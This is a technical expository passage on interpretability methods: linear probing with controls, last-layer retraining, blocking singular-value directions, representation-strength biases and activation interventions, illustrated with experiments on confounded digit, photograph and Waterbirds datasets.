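An experimenter can tell these two networks apart by training a linear decoder on the frozen activations, as Hermann and Lampinen did with their coloured objects. The decoder predicts the shape from the sign of $w \cdot h + c$. This is only a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so the decoder does little of the recognition itself.

Colour and shape must vary independently in the decoder's images, as they did in that experiment. On a diagonal set, every network that fits the labels also passes the test for shape, because its output layer is already a decoder that scores 100%. A "shape" decoder that reads only the colour drops to 50% on balanced images.

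High accuracy on balanced images can still mislead, because some of it may come from what the decoder learned in its own training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) recommends also training the decoder on a control task, whose labels only the decoder could have learned. A good decoder does well on the real task and badly on the control task. An untrained network is another useful baseline, since a cue can be decodable even when the network's weights are random.

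Failure to decode a cue is weak evidence that the cue is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that such a failure shows only that a linear decoder could not read the cue at the chosen layer. For example, two activations that hold the inputs of an XOR function determine its value, but no linear decoder can compute that value from them.

### Decoding the lower half of a domino

Perfect confounding had led to 0% accuracy on the worst combination in the three sets of joined images. Kirichenko and colleagues wanted to know what their networks had stored about the lower half of these images.

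They first tried replacing the top digit with black. But a black square looks more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels. A network could therefore put every such image in the same class, regardless of what it stored about the lower half. So they set aside 20% of the training data, balanced the four combinations in it, and trained a decoder on the output of the final convolutional layer.

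When the halves agreed in 99% or 95% of the training images, the decoder read the lower half almost as accurately as a network trained on the lower half alone. This held for all three kinds of lower half, including photographs.

At exactly 100%, the results depended on what was in the lower half. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the top digits only, then fitted a new last layer to the joined images. This network had never learned anything from a lower half:

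| Lower half | Decoded from the network trained on digits only | Decoded from the network trained on both halves |
|---|---|---|
| digit 7 or 9 | 92.5% | 99% |
| coat or dress | 92.1% | comparable |
| car or truck | 61.4% | comparable |

The control shows that a decoding accuracy of about 92% on clothing is not proof that the network learned to tell coats from dresses, because filters learned from a 0 and a 1 supported the same accuracy. For photographs, there is no sign that perfectly confounded training stored anything that digit training would not have supplied. Only the lower digits were clearly easier to decode after training on both halves. Because the network's answers still followed the top digit, this is the experiment's best evidence of a cue that a network stored but did not use.

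Even this comparison is imperfect, because the control network trained only on images with a blank lower half. A stricter control would train on images with a 7 or a 9 placed there at random, so that the same strokes would appear in the same place without predicting the label.

The optimiser also affects what a decoder can recover. Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam gave higher decoded accuracy on joined digits and photographs, which measures what the network stored rather than the answers it gave.

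### Retraining the last layer

A decoder on the final activations has the same form as the network's output layer, so it can replace that layer. Kirichenko and colleagues call this deep feature reweighting. They discard the output layer, fit a new one on a small balanced set and leave every other weight unchanged. The decoding accuracies above are therefore also the accuracies of the retrained networks.

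They tried the same repair on coloured digits, with five colours and five classes of two digits each. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of class and colour:

| Agreement between colour and class in training | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without the correlation scored 94.5%. So even at 100% correlation, a network that always failed on some combination still contained most of the information needed to recognise the digits. It is unclear how much of that information came from training, because the digits-only control was run only on the joined images.

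Retraining changes which cue the network uses, because the balanced images, labelled by the harder cue, give the new layer information that the original training set lacked. A jump from 0% to 77.3% is evidence about what the activations contained, but the original network's answers still followed colour.

Pretrained networks need particular care because they may have learned useful features before seeing the confounded training set. The Waterbirds networks that scored 38.4% on their worst combination reached 94% when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the background with plain grey, but their ImageNet weights already held much of what was needed. On the standard Waterbirds set, where 95% of backgrounds match, a new last layer scored 88.7% with ImageNet weights that had never been trained on Waterbirds, 92.9% with ImageNet weights that had, and 53.9% when the network had started from random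 weights.

On Waterbirds, a network's score for a complete picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in the earlier example of a network that computes $2a + b$. The networks were using the bird, the harder cue, all along, but the background often outweighed it.

A new last layer does not always remove the easier cue's influence. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined medical data and concluded that retrained networks remain susceptible to it. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured what remains on joined digits and photographs, with labels that followed the photograph and digits that correlated with it. They replaced one half of an image at a time with the same half of another image and recorded $E$, the total change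 in the network's outputs. The photograph's share of the influence is the average of

$$\frac{E_{\text{photo}}}{E_{\text{photo}} + E_{\text{digit}}}.$$

The share was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% after last-layer retraining. A network trained with uninformative digits reached 95.6%, so retraining closed a little under half of the gap.

Chew and Wang attribute the problem to the averaging step before the output layer. Individual channels responded to the digit in one place and the photograph in another, and averaging over the whole image merged the two responses into one number. When they replaced the average with a learned weighting of positions and retrained that weighting as well, the photograph's share rose to 95.2%. A linear layer can still recover a feature from mixed inputs if the mixtures are suitable. For example, it can add $a + b$ and $a - b$ to get $2a$. But ordinary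 training doesn't require the network to produce such mixtures.

### Blocking the strongest directions

A newer method makes networks attend to the photograph without any balanced images. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts ranked by strength:

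$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each part detects one pattern $v_i$ in the layer's input and outputs $u_i$, scaled by $\sigma_i$. Yunis assumes that the top-ranked parts carry the cues the network relies on most.

The method blocks these parts. After training a network normally, Yunis collects the top three input patterns from each layer except the last, and starts again from new random weights. Throughout the second round, every update and the weights themselves pass through the projection

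$$W \leftarrow W\,(I - \tilde V \tilde V^{\top}),$$

where the columns of $\tilde V$ are the collected patterns. A layer constrained in this way gives no response to any of them. Each round adds three more patterns per layer to the list, for up to 50 rounds.

Yunis tested this on the original digit-and-photograph set with a small fully connected network, swapping either the digit or the photograph in each test image for one from the other class. The error rate is therefore the share of images that the network classified by the swapped half. In the first round, swapping the digit produced almost 100% error and swapping the photograph changed nothing. The two strongest patterns in the first layer were digit detectors. Networks in later rounds used increasingly fine details of the digits, then turned to the photographs, and eventually classified by the photograph on more than 70% of images whose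 halves conflicted.

This is consistent with the claim that ordinarily trained networks rely totally on the digit, because the first round is ordinary training and it reproduced that result in another network. The later networks were trained on a different problem, because the blocking had destroyed much of the digit's signal. Shah and colleagues had already shown that networks can learn the photographs when trained on them alone. Yunis adds a way to get a network to learn them without specifying which half is which. However, error on ordinary new images rose over the rounds, and choosing a round in which the network follows the photograph still requires conflict images.

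The decoding results are less clear than the answers. A linear decoder identified the photograph with 65.1% accuracy from the middle layers of five early-round networks, and with 69.3% accuracy from those of five late-round networks. The late figure varied by 3.9 percentage points, almost as much as the difference between the two. Yunis also notes that the decoder was nearly as large as the original network, which probably raised both figures. Without an untrained network for comparison, we can't conclude from the 65.1% that the early networks had learned anything about the photographs.

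The method also failed to scale to ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet photographs. A decoder for new categories did about as well on an ensemble made by blocking (30.4%) as on one made by changing only the random start (29.8%). Yunis suspects that the larger networks rebuilt the same features in directions that had not been blocked.

### Equal roles, unequal strength

In a confounded set, a cue may be hard to decode because the network could solve the task without it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, ruled out that explanation by making every cue necessary. They used statistically independent cues and gave the networks a separate output for each one.

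In the simplest experiment, a four-layer network received 32 binary digits. One output had to report a single digit, and the other had to report whether the sum of four different digits was odd or even. The network learned both perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues then measured the share of the variation in its activations that each cue explained:

$$R^2_f = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W_f f - h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h\rVert^2},$$

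where $f$ is the cue's value, $W_f$ is the best linear prediction of the activations from it, and $h$ is measured from its average. This runs in the opposite direction from decoding, since it predicts the activations from the cue. In the last layer before the output, the easy cue explained over 50% of the variation and the hard one only around 5%, according to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*.

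Learning order accounts for part of the gap, which narrowed but did not close when the researchers taught the network the hard cue first. The rest arose because a network can compute a hard cue in more than one way. For example, it can build XOR from simpler functions in several ways, which produce different activations. When the researchers also counted every pattern of the hard cue's inputs, the gap disappeared.

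Factors unrelated to difficulty also had an effect. Cues present in 10% of the examples explained less variation than equally hard cues present in 50%. In transformers that output eight cues in sequence, the earlier ones were generally stronger in the layer just before the output.

The order of representation strength could even reverse between architectures. When networks were trained to name colour, shape and texture together, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly and ResNets represented shape most strongly, although both learned colour fastest and shape slowest. How strongly the activations represent a cue is therefore an unreliable guide to how available the cue is or how much the network uses it.

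These imbalances affect decoding whenever the experimenter simplifies the activations first, often by keeping only the first few principal components, the directions with the most variation. With two components, the researchers could still decode the easy cue perfectly, but their accuracy on the hard cue was at chance. They needed at least four components to decode the hard cue above chance. An experimenter who looked at only the first two would conclude that the network had never learned it.

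Similarity analysis has the same weakness. It lists the distances between a network's activations for every pair of inputs, then correlates that list with another network's. If one cue explains ten times as much variation as another, a difference in that cue adds ten times as much to the squared distance, and the weaker cue hardly affects the list. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy cues.

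Lampinen and colleagues froze networks that had learned both an easy cue and a harder one, then trained new classifiers on the networks' activations, using a label that the two cues predicted equally well. The more reliable the cues were, the more the classifiers favoured the easy one. So even when a network contains both cues in usable form, a new last layer trained on confounded data will tend to adopt the easier one.

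### Changing the activations

The direct test of whether a network uses stored information is to change that information and see whether the network's answer changes. Lampinen and colleagues did this by adding the average difference between activations with a cue present and absent. Shifting activations along the hard cue's direction reversed the network's answer for that cue and didn't change its answer for the easy cue unless the shift was extremely large. The hard cue had a full effect on behaviour despite its 5% share.

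Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer trained to count objects and found that the activations that affected its answer were not always the ones from which the count could be decoded. They copied activations from an image with two objects into the model as it processed an image with one. In the middle layers, copying the activations at the position of an object that both images shared changed the answer from 1 to 2, although a decoder read the count poorly there. In the final layers, the decoder was over 90% accurate at such positions, but copying had no effect. A network may therefore use a cue at a position where the cue is hard to decode.

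The direction a decoder finds may also differ from the one the network uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a decoder for true and false statements in a language model into smaller features and removed some of them. Removing features chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing those most closely aligned with the decoder. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that decoders fitted without a penalty on large weights read a quantity well along directions the network did not use. It recommends choosing the penalty that makes interventions work best, rather than the one that gives the best decoding.

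Shifting the activations in the last layer adds little to a behavioural test. If the output weights are $v$, moving from the average square to the average triangle changes the score by $v \cdot (\bar h_{\text{triangle}} - \bar h_{\text{square}})$. On balanced images, this is the average difference between the network's scores for triangles and squares, which an experimenter can compute from the outputs alone. Interventions are more useful in earlier layers, where they can help locate where a network stops using shape.

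Evidence about the adopted cue therefore has to come from changing an image or an activation and recording the network's output. Decoding answers a different question, and its results support narrower conclusions:

| Result after perfectly confounded training | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| answers follow colour on conflict images | colour decides when the cues disagree | whether shape affects the scores, and whether the network stores it |
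| shape is decodable on balanced images | the activations contain information about shape | whether training put it there, and whether the network uses it |
| shape is more decodable than in a suitable control network | training on the images added information about shape | whether the network uses it |
| shape is not decodable | a linear decoder can't read it at that layer | whether it is present in another form or layer |
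| a new last layer classifies by shape | the stored information is enough for that task | which cue the original network used |
| colour explains more variation than shape | colour is the stronger signal in that layer | which cue has more effect on the answer |
| changing only the shape information changes the answer | the network uses that information on those images | whether it does so on other images |
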